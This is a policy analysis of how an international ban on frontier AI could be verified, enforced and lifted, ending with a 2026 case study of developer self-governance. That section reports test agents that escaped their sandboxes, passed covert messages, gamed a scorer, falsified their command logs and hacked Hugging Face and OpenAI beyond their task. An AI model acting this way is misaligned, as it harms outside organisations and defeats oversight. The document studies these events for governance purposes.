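Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence to work best against secret projects. For known developers, he prefers automated reviews of code and of what AI models are doing, with a human inspector stepping in only if the software finds something suspicious. He also sees great value in checking every training run on monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods. A secret team might discover a better algorithm on eight chips, but it would risk detection if it then used the algorithm in a large declared data centre.

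Several of these measures have precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. AI companies already use software to screen customers' requests for prohibited content, and could have it screen for AI research too. Proving to a foreign inspector that the software screened every request would be much harder. No one has tested whether these measures could together enforce a research ban, and Scher remains uncertain how easy verification would be.

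### Which red lines can outsiders check?

Inspectors need different access to verify different prohibitions. Once a developer has released a model, outsiders can check some of its behaviour without permission. Anyone with an account can test whether it will help with a weapon or pretend to be human. But even if testers repeatedly fail to get it to do these things, someone else might succeed.

Verifying a limit on the size of training runs requires less access to a company's research. But inspectors would still have to find any hidden clusters, and they would need some access to code and data if sensor readings were inconclusive.

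Checking limits on the capabilities of unreleased models requires access to the models. Inspectors must also confirm that the model they tested is the one the company uses. Scher and Thiergart think a secure enclave could show that the two have identical code and weights. Even then, the test could miss a dangerous ability, especially if the model can detect that it is being tested.

A ban on AI self-improvement is even harder to check from outside. Chip counts and power readings would not show whether a person had approved the work, as the IDAIS red line requires. An inspector would have to know who started the work, what the AI model did at each stage, and whether a person understood the change before approving it. This would require access to code, internal messages and records of the model's activity, probably all the time. If the company falsified its records, its staff might be the only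 people able to reveal this.

Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could confirm that a model used less than a certain amount of computation or scored below a certain mark without knowing whether this made the world safer. Drafters can't use these methods to determine where to set the limit.

### Inspection without spying

An inspector who can read a developer's code can also steal it, and a foreign government could use the same access to find weaknesses in the company's computers or learn about its military work. Managed access would protect a developer less well than it protects a chemical plant.

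The next table combines the judgements of Baker and colleagues, Avellar and Grunewald and Scher with the 2026 tests.

| Method | Readiness | What the developer has to reveal |
|---|---|---|
| On-site chip inspections | In use for export controls | Layout of the data centre, and the number and type of chips |
| Location from signal delays | Rudimentary prototype, with an Nvidia version in development | Identity and rough location of each chip |
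| Current and power sensors | Small laboratory tests | When chips are training or running models, and how busy they are |
| Network taps | Mostly designs | Data passing between chips, though inspectors might see only an encoded version |
| Security features in chips | Basic versions on sale, but doubtful against states | Depends on the design, up to a full record of code and models |
| Repeating part of a training run | Needs a facility that both sides trust | Code, data and weights, at least to that facility |
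| Whistleblower programmes | Ready to use | Whatever employees report |
| Interviews | Ready to use, with uncertain results | What staff know about the company's projects |
| National intelligence | In use | Nothing voluntarily, although agencies may collect trade secrets |
| Resident auditors and code review | Precedents in other industries | Research plans, code and internal records |

The methods governments could use soonest are quite intrusive, with a few exceptions such as whistleblower programmes. Scher and Thiergart are right that physical access can make up for missing technology, but China objects to that kind of access. Better technology could therefore make an agreement politically easier as well as more reliable.

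Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway that would let inspectors check a data centre's traffic without reading it. All data entering or leaving would pass through the device, which would calculate a hash for each piece. A hash is a short code that changes if the data changes but can't practically be used to reconstruct it. Inspectors would keep only the hashes, leaving the data with the developer. They could later pick some hashes and require the developer to send the matching data to a secure facility, which would check whether the declared work had produced that data.

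The gateway would also have to stop both sides from hiding messages in the traffic. An operator could, for example, encode secret information in tiny delays between packets of data, so the gateway would change the timing. It would replace unused or freely chosen parts of each packet's label with random numbers that both sides had helped to generate. The developer could use a simple optical splitter to watch everything that went to the inspectors. Neither side would need to trust a processor that the other had supplied.

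The system is still only a design. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The system would make it harder to get the results of secret work out of the data centre, but would not directly prevent the work. It also depends on the secure facility, on exact repetition of AI calculations, and on guards who can stop anyone from carrying data out on a disk or installing a hidden transmitter.

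Baker and colleagues would also protect confidentiality by limiting inspections to projects that use thousands of chips for months. This would exempt universities, small companies and most of the public, but also the 80-chip cluster. To enforce a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a government would have to monitor many more organisations and accept a greater risk of abuse.

Scher warns that a country's own officials could use monitoring of researchers for political repression or to suppress legitimate work. Chip features that can stop prohibited computation could also let whoever controls them switch off a rival's data centre. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. This would prevent one government from abusing the power alone, though it might also let a violator's ally block a justified shutdown.

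Another proposal is to let an AI model read the confidential material. It could examine a company's code and tell inspectors only that it had found a prohibited training method, without revealing how the method worked. Developers already use similar tools to find bugs. But Scher notes that a company might trick the reviewing model, or the model might sabotage the review. The two governments would also have to agree on which model to use, and the companies under inspection make most of the capable ones.

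## Models of enforcement, withdrawal and the lifting of a ban

Once inspectors have found a violation, other states need a response that makes cheating worse for the violator than complying. They must also be willing to carry it out, even though most penalties hurt both sides. Baker and colleagues list reciprocal non-compliance, sanctions, export controls, the withdrawal of security guarantees or shared AI benefits, and cyber or physical attacks. They write that these threats would ideally deter violations so well that nobody would have to act on them.

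### What states can threaten

The mildest penalty for breaking an agreement is a bad reputation, which makes later agreements harder to get. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects this to be a great power's main reason to comply if other members cannot shut down its AI projects. But Finke is unsure whether a state with advanced AI would still gain much from trading with states that lack it. If not, the penalty would weaken just as the violation gave the state advanced AI.

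Sanctions are one model for enforcing a ban. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that a state that violates the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can lose access to peaceful nuclear technology and face action by the UN Security Council. However, the United States and China could each veto Council action against themselves, and North Korea built nuclear weapons despite years of sanctions.

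Denying a violator chips would hurt it more than most trade restrictions because so few companies make chips. But the violator would keep the chips it already had, so an embargo works better against a project that needs several more years than against one that is almost finished.

Shared control of hardware could act faster. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) distinguishes between agreements in which chips only provide evidence of compliance, leaving states to punish violations by other means, and agreements in which the chips enforce the rules themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design that would spread thousands of security blocks across a chip, each able to disable an essential part of the chip unless the block kept receiving permission. Designing such chips would take years, and replacing existing chips with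 them would take longer, so governments could not threaten this penalty today.

### A simple repeated game

Game theorists study these threats with repeated games, in which the same players choose again in every period. Suppose two governments choose between restraint and racing. Each gets R per period if both show restraint and P if both race. A government that races while the other shows restraint gets T, where T > R > P.

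The other government takes k periods to detect the cheating, then races forever. The weight d, between 0 and 1, is how much a government values the next period compared with the present one. The two choices are then worth:

restraint = R ÷ (1 − d)

cheating = [T × (1 − d^k) + P × d^k] ÷ (1 − d)

Restraint is at least as good as cheating if:

d^k ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P)

For example, if T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. The discount factor d must then be at least 0.5 if detection takes one period and at least 0.79 if it takes three. A government with a d of 0.7 would therefore comply if inspectors needed one period to detect cheating, but would cheat if they needed three.

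These thresholds depend on the payoffs. If T were 9, a detection delay of three periods would require a d of about 0.91. Even a patient government has no reason to hold back if it expects the other to race, so mutual racing is also stable.

### Violations that cannot be undone

The threat in this game works only if retaliation can take away what the cheat has gained. Suppose there is a chance q that the violator has won permanently by the time the other side responds, and goes on receiving T forever. The condition becomes:

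d^k × (1 − q) ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P)

With the same payoffs, no amount of patience is enough to deter a violation once q exceeds 0.5. If a single violation is certain to give the violator a permanent win, the threat of later racing has no effect.

Retaliation also cannot undo the publication of a model's weights, even if the publisher gains no lasting advantage. Other states could punish the publisher, which might deter the next one, but they could not recall the copies already available to criminals and to states outside the agreement. A thief or a disgruntled employee could cause the same damage without any government having decided to cheat. Enforcement therefore has to prevent publication, through security and control over who can copy the weights.

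An illegal training run is easier to reverse if the weights have stayed in one place. The violator could delete them under supervision, though inspectors would struggle to prove that no copy remained.

### How long a pause could last

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped, because most of its progress comes from learning what the leader has done, and it has less to learn as the gap closes. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret project would need only 8.6 months to catch up if it began one year into the pause, and 5.7 months if it began after two.

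In this model, a violation can be punished only if inspectors discover it before the follower catches up. Inspectors therefore have to find violations faster as the pause goes on, which costs more. In Gan's example, cooperation remains worth its cost until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, includes a five-year pause, which would need much cheaper monitoring or other changes to last.

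Inspectors do not need to be nearly certain of catching a cheat. In the example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, successful cheating 3.2 and an open race 1.0. A 32% chance of detection in time is enough to make cheating no better than cooperation:

0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 ≈ 2.5

However, a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time, which may be tolerable in a trade agreement but not in one meant to prevent a catastrophe.

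Gan writes that the values placed on survival and strategic control are not based on evidence, so the dates are not forecasts. The model also assumes that a temporary lead is decisive. Under its figures for technical progress, a follower that cheated from the start would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would still reach the final level of capability first.

Fear of catastrophe can reduce the temptation to cheat. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that a moratorium on superintelligence is in a state's own interest if the state considers losing control costly enough. Sometimes both states prefer a joint pause but each fears that the other will race, so they mainly need reassurance that the other will pause too. When neither has much of a lead and both value winning more than they fear disaster, both race.

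The model uses a 15% chance of catastrophe in a race, based on surveys of AI researchers. The same figure can be used in a much simpler calculation, in which a government gains nothing by pausing and is certain to win a prize worth 1 by racing if no catastrophe occurs. Racing is then worth 0.85 − 0.15C, where C is the harm from a catastrophe, so the government would race unless C exceeded about 5.7. Some governments might consider the harm from human extinction far greater than that, while others might not believe the 15% figure. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

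Fear also weakens the threat of retaliation. A government that considers racing extremely dangerous may prefer falling behind to resuming the race after another state cheats. In Gan's example, a race between both countries carries a 40% chance of catastrophe. With the other numbers unchanged, resuming the race would no longer be worthwhile if that chance rose above about 53%. To deter cheating, such a government would need a penalty that did not increase the danger.

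### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed sabotage as a penalty in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect states to sabotage any rival AI project that threatens their survival because the rival could either gain overwhelming power from it or lose control of it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would first spy on the project and issue warnings, then escalate from covert sabotage to cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and, at the extreme, attacks on other targets.

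Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), states would act before an attack, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after one. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM with American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. Their main red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. They hope the threat of sabotage will push states to accept inspections and eventually an enforceable agreement.

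MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this red line comes too late and is too hard to see. AI can take over research gradually, so no single step clearly justifies an attack. Inspections would make the line easier to see, but under MAIM a state gets inspections by threatening to attack over a line it cannot yet monitor. MIRI would rather draw the line much earlier, at chip production or large concentrations of chips.

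Sabotage might also only delay a project, since developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the small sample of tabletop exercises that MIRI's analyst had seen, sabotage slowed AI projects but never stopped them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also expects deterrence to slow AI rather than halt it permanently, and warns that if projects became resistant to cyberattacks, only the threat of missile strikes would remain.

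A state might not dare to carry out such a threat. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while governments treat AI training as normal business. In 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

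Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise threshold. The United States has never specified which cyberattacks on its infrastructure would lead to nuclear retaliation, yet nobody has taken down its power grid with one. They also argue that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which is long enough to respond, and that the race itself creates the danger of war. This last point is fair, but it does not show that announcing threats would make war less likely.

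Hendrycks and Khoja quote the RAND Corporation's *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) as arguing that a state loses essentially as much by stopping a project voluntarily as by having it sabotaged. On this view, the state might as well go ahead with the project. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats aimed at the riskiest methods would encourage rivals to choose safer ones, and that protecting a project against attack would use up resources. Their answer works for a narrow ban on fully automated research, because other research could continue, but it is much weaker for a ban on all frontier development, which leaves no safer alternative.

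Under MAIM, projects must also be secure enough to keep models from terrorists and other non-state groups, but open enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage them, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). A leak of weights would be irreversible, so deliberately weak security is a dangerous basis for a prohibition.

Some RAND researchers would instead reduce the rewards of winning. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) favours mutual restraint and resilience over threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also seeks to deter conflict through resilience. A country that could withstand a rival's temporary lead would have less reason to attack, and the rival would have less to gain from cheating.

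### Penalties that reach developers

All these threats are aimed at governments, but most frontier developers are companies. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which governments own and operate. Sanctions on the United States would affect an American developer only if the US government responded by stopping the developer, or if the sanctions happened to cut off its customers or suppliers. The company could keep the profits from a violation while the rest of the country bore most of the cost.

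Fines reach the company directly, but they may be too small. The highest fine in the EU's AI Act is 7% of turnover, so a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would pay at most $3.5 billion. If it expected a 50% chance of getting caught, the expected fine would be $1.75 billion, far less than a breakthrough model might earn. A company also cannot pay more than it owns, so no fine could match the harm from a global catastrophe.

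Losing access to computing power is a better deterrent than a penalty that only punishes, because it can also stop the project. Cloud companies can suspend a developer's account, limit the chips it uses or refuse to run an unlicensed model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests revoking licences to use computing power. But a customer can move to a cloud company in a country with laxer rules, and a developer with its own data centre does not need a cloud company.

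Prison sentences and bans on running a company would personally affect the managers who decide whether to comply, whereas a company can treat a fine as a business expense. Such penalties would work best if the law required a named executive to approve each large training run, so that prosecutors did not have to work out who was responsible. This argument is based on the incentives managers face, not on experience with AI developers.

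None of this would deter a developer whose government had ordered it to break the ban, because the same government would control the prosecutors. Other states would have to penalise the government instead. A treaty therefore needs both kinds of penalty, and it should treat a government that promptly shuts down an illegal project differently from one that protects it.

### Leaving an agreement

A state can also escape a ban legally by withdrawing. Finke examined eight cases: START, the Washington Naval Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris Agreement, and the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer with its Montreal Protocol. None states criteria for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Their clauses on ending obligations mostly cover a fixed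 duration or the departure of a single member.

Several arms treaties let a state leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, arguing that the treaty stopped it from defending itself against terrorists and rogue states. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many other members still do not recognise the withdrawal.

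A state may still be able to withdraw from a treaty that has no withdrawal clause. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows this if all parties consent, if they intended to allow withdrawal, or if the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Under strict conditions, a state may also invoke a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances. Finke gives one likely example, in which an outsider gains a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members.

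Finke would let members withdraw with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. Finke considers an outsider that has acquired enough chips to match the members' largest permitted training run and is starting to build a data centre. A longer notice period could leave members bound by the limit while the outsider caught up. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in an earlier study of 86 international agreements.

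The same clause would let a member leave because it wanted to race. The others would at least get four months' warning, which a secret violation would not give them. If no outsider could realistically develop frontier AI, Finke would not include a withdrawal clause.

### When to lift the limits

A ban also needs a way to end when it is no longer necessary. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted, members would have to decide when AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. Finke uses the term "relaxation condition" for a condition that, once met, loosens a limit. If the agreement caps training computation, members could raise the cap in steps.

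Finke judges possible conditions by four qualities, in this order of importance:

- **Accuracy:** the condition reflects whether the danger has really fallen, even when companies try to satisfy its wording without making AI safer.
- **Preservation of sovereignty:** governments keep enough control to leave or change course if their assessment changes.
- **Verifiability:** everyone can tell when the condition has been met.
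- **Precedent:** similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

The ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s and also expect large economic benefits from AI. The ratings below are Finke's own qualitative judgements.

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
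| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions specified later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

Of the conditions for lifting a ban, only preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, has high accuracy. A council of experts could decide when there had been enough progress. But governments might weigh unemployment against extinction differently from the experts, or accept more risk. The more power the council had, the more sovereignty each government would give up, and a government that felt trapped might break the agreement before the condition was met. If an important member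 did so, the condition's accuracy would be of little use.

More specific tests for lifting a ban have problems too. Members could require a capable model that nobody can trick into giving harmful answers. In one study that Finke cites, invited testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to defeat a model's safeguards, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. An absence of incidents is even weaker evidence, because models trained under the limits might be safe while larger ones were not. Someone who wanted to keep the ban could also cause incidents deliberately.

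Finke therefore recommends an agreement that lasts five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. The conditions would apply only if members accepted them, which protects members' sovereignty. If members could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

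This leaves the hardest question to people who should know more by then, but it also gives a government that wants to resume the AI race a reason to reject every proposal and wait for the agreement to end. Finke suggests that approval by a smaller group of members could be enough. Drafters could also keep the limits in force until members agreed to lift them, though governments might then be less willing to join.

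Baker and colleagues, however, think states probably cannot prevent violations of a fixed computation limit forever, because better chips and algorithms make it easier to violate. They suggest using the time the limit provides to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. Members should also decide on larger training runs and the publication of weights separately, because they can lower a training cap again but cannot undo a release.

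## How developers have governed themselves, and what happened in 2026

Until governments agree on limits and on terms for lifting them, developers decide for themselves when to stop. Most of the leading Western companies have published policies stating their promises. In 2026, models from several of these companies broke into other organisations' computers, which was the first serious test of those promises.

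### What the safety frameworks promise

Most of the twelve frontier safety frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 cover the same main dangers. Eleven cover biological or chemical weapons, eleven cover some form of cyberattack, and eleven include measures to protect a model's weights from theft. Only six list AI that automates AI research, which several of the proposed prohibitions are meant to stop. Those six are from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon.

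Developers differ most on when to halt. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft set conditions for halting both the development and the release of a model. Amazon, xAI and Naver set them only for release, so they could keep training a model they considered too dangerous to release, and keep using it themselves. Magic and NVIDIA set them only for development, and Cohere set none for either.

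The wording of developers' commitments also varies. Meta promised to stop development if a model reached its critical risk threshold and the company could not reduce the risk. OpenAI sets requirements for two levels of capability. A model with "High" capability needs strong safeguards before release and suitable security during development. A model with "Critical" capability needs safeguards against severe harm throughout development, even if the company never plans to release it. Amazon promised only that its developers would "apply appropriate safeguards", and xAI described procedures that it "may utilize".

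In each case the company decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they are flexible, but that flexibility also makes its decisions harder for outsiders to dispute. xAI and Magic rely more on test scores, which are easier to check, but only if the test measures the danger well.

No Chinese company is among the twelve, so the comparison is not evidence of what DeepSeek or Alibaba would do. It also covers promises rather than conduct, and companies can change their promises.

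### Anthropic's changed promise

Anthropic introduced the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the original policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy matched each level of capability with the safeguards it required.

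Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own plans. Anthropic publishes its safety goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and its assessments of danger in Risk Reports, and the policy has rules for outside review of those reports. An appendix covers commitments that relate to competitors. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

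In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to keep what had worked, improve the rest, and make its decisions more transparent. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by someone who had pushed for the change, gives a more personal explanation. It points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. It concedes that people easily got the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for it.

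Critics dispute that the old promise was always conditional. A LessWrong commenter on the new policy argues that the earlier text stated clearly when Anthropic would pause and read as an unconditional commitment, which makes the change "massive". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word, and that some now consider all such commitments worthless.

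The critics have the stronger case about what readers could reasonably expect. A promise to pause matters most when competitors are close behind, which is when the new policy would release Anthropic from it. But a company that stops alone may only let a less careful one take the lead, so keeping the old promise might have achieved little.

Anthropic has kept changing its policy. In April it made what it called two minor clarifications. It also announced that it had met two of its roadmap goals and replaced one of them with more detailed goals. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Revising the policy this often makes it harder for outsiders to know which promise to hold the company to.

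### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious known failure of a developer's internal controls began as a safety test in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each require an AI agent to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a code, called a flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that its models had never solved 198 of the tasks, some of which were impossible.

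OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and had not meant to let the agents reach the internet or each other. But the sandboxes shared a service called Artifactory that agents could install software from. Agents discovered that they could leave messages there by creating folders with coded names. They could also make the service send requests to the internet for them.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, investigated what happened next. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Most of the agents were looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. They had quickly worked out how to generate the flags, but believed the scorer would also check their records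 to see how they had done it.

About 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Some wrote in their reasoning that this was outside their task, but joined in anyway. The attack could not have improved their scores, because OpenAI had never implemented the check they were trying to get around.

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from a tool the company used to monitor its security.

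The agents also worked out how to make their records show a different command from the one they had run, which matters for anyone who hopes to verify an AI agreement from a developer's logs. Wijk and colleagues found such falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, all on a small scale.

#### Who noticed

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company replaced the stolen credentials and reported the incident to law enforcement. It disclosed the intrusion publicly on 16 July without knowing who was responsible.

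OpenAI says that a security alert on 19 July led it to the agents' activity, and that it connected this activity to Hugging Face the next day. But the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, states that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. On either account, the agents had been outside their sandboxes for more than a week.

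OpenAI had also missed earlier signs. An agent left the first message on Artifactory during a training run on 12 May, and another reached the internet two weeks later. An internal team saw both kinds of behaviour in late May. But when the agents' activity caused Artifactory to fail in early July, the people leading the response did not know about the message board. They rebuilt the service and removed exposed credentials, which happened to erase the board. The tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents had built a new board.

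OpenAI ran these tests with fewer safeguards than it uses for its customers, to find out what the models could do. It concluded in its technical report that the guardrails on its commercial products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. So the company had a safeguard that might have caught the attack, but did not use it where the models were least restrained. A framework built mainly around release decisions can easily leave this gap.

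#### What the investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warning signs in May and most of the attack on OpenAI's own systems. The company's handling of the incident was also out of scope. OpenAI could remove non-public information and limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty.

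The investigators took no payment, but they accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. They also admit that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, and the report is critical enough to make that believable, but investigators who depend on a company's invitation have a reason to soften their criticism.

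In a LessWrong discussion of the report, a critic called the terms extremely restrictive and argued for the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. METR also thinks a full investigation needs more access than it received. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants to run the models involved, interview staff, and search the training data for earlier incidents of the same kind.

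### Other breaches and the pauses

OpenAI was not alone. Anadolu Agency reported that on 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. Meta has also acknowledged that its models hacked. Chinese models have had less scrutiny, but The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports Cohere's claim that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to send a file from a sandbox to a server in Beijing.

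According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports that the company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* notes that companies across the industry often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

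OpenAI stopped some of its work twice. In August it announced a pause in frontier training and moved resources to safety, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). *Path to Astra*, the company's own account, says that reinforcement learning of models meant for release paused for two weeks and that the company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

About three weeks later, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. This time it set teams of AI agents to attack its defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day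 pause over security concerns*. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the new approach as building an offline world for the models.

In late September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Later in the year, Anthropic postponed its next pre-training run by six weeks.

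| Event in 2026 | Who first made the problem public | Who decided what to do | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Hugging Face | OpenAI, with its Safety and Security Committee overseeing the review | Transcripts from dates that OpenAI chose, plus Hugging Face's own records |
| Anthropic's breaches | Anthropic | Anthropic | The company's account and the victims' records |
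| OpenAI's August pause | Followed the Hugging Face breach | OpenAI | The company's announcements |
| OpenAI's September pause | OpenAI | OpenAI | The company's description of its repairs and tests |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | The Wall Street Journal | OpenAI | Whether the model went on sale |
| Next Claude run postponed | Anthropic | Anthropic | The company's announcements |

### Did self-government work?

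Someone who trusts the companies can point out that OpenAI interrupted its training and shelved a model it could have sold, though no law or court forced it to. It also locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible for the July attack, published a detailed report, and let critics in while its own investigation was still underway. A regulator would have needed months to understand what had happened, and might have ordered less than OpenAI chose to do.

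However, OpenAI stopped only after its agents had harmed an outsider. People inside the company had seen the behaviour more than six weeks before the attack, but testing continued. The changes it made in August did not prevent the escape in September. The pauses were also short. One lasted two weeks and the other 11 days, about 7% of a year in total, and neither covered everything the company did.

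On this evidence, developers can stop once the damage is visible, but are much worse at acting on a warning. Stopping late may be tolerable for a computer break-in, since Hugging Face could replace its passwords and repair its servers, but it would be no use against a pandemic or a permanent loss of control. The case for leaving decisions to developers is therefore weakest for the harms that a universal prohibition should cover. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the three investigators calls the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

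This judgement rests on few cases, and the publicised ones are not a fair sample. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many tests produced its 80 losses of control. The rate would be one in ten if it ran 800 comparable tests, but one in a thousand if it ran 80,000. Incidents that nobody noticed are also missing from the public record, and a company that watches its models closely will find and report more incidents than one that doesn't, so a clean record may be a sign of poor monitoring.

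The companies' motives are just as uncertain. OpenAI may have paused out of caution, to limit the legal damage, or because its engineers could not safely run the experiments anyway, and it would have made the same announcement in each case. We also cannot tell from the record how developers would have behaved under a binding rule on when to stop, because none of them was subject to one.

### Stopping together

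In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a way for developers to share the burden of stopping. Each developer would test its models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause certain work and notify the others, who would pause related work too. They would study the capability, add safeguards, and resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds.

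Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to get developers to pause. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or sign an agreement that says when they must. They could all hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any of their models failed the auditor's tests. Or a law could require both the tests and the pause.

Even the notification step might have helped in 2026. Anthropic's earliest breach happened in April, three months before the attack on Hugging Face. If Anthropic noticed it then and had been required to tell its competitors, OpenAI would have had another reason to take the signs in May seriously.

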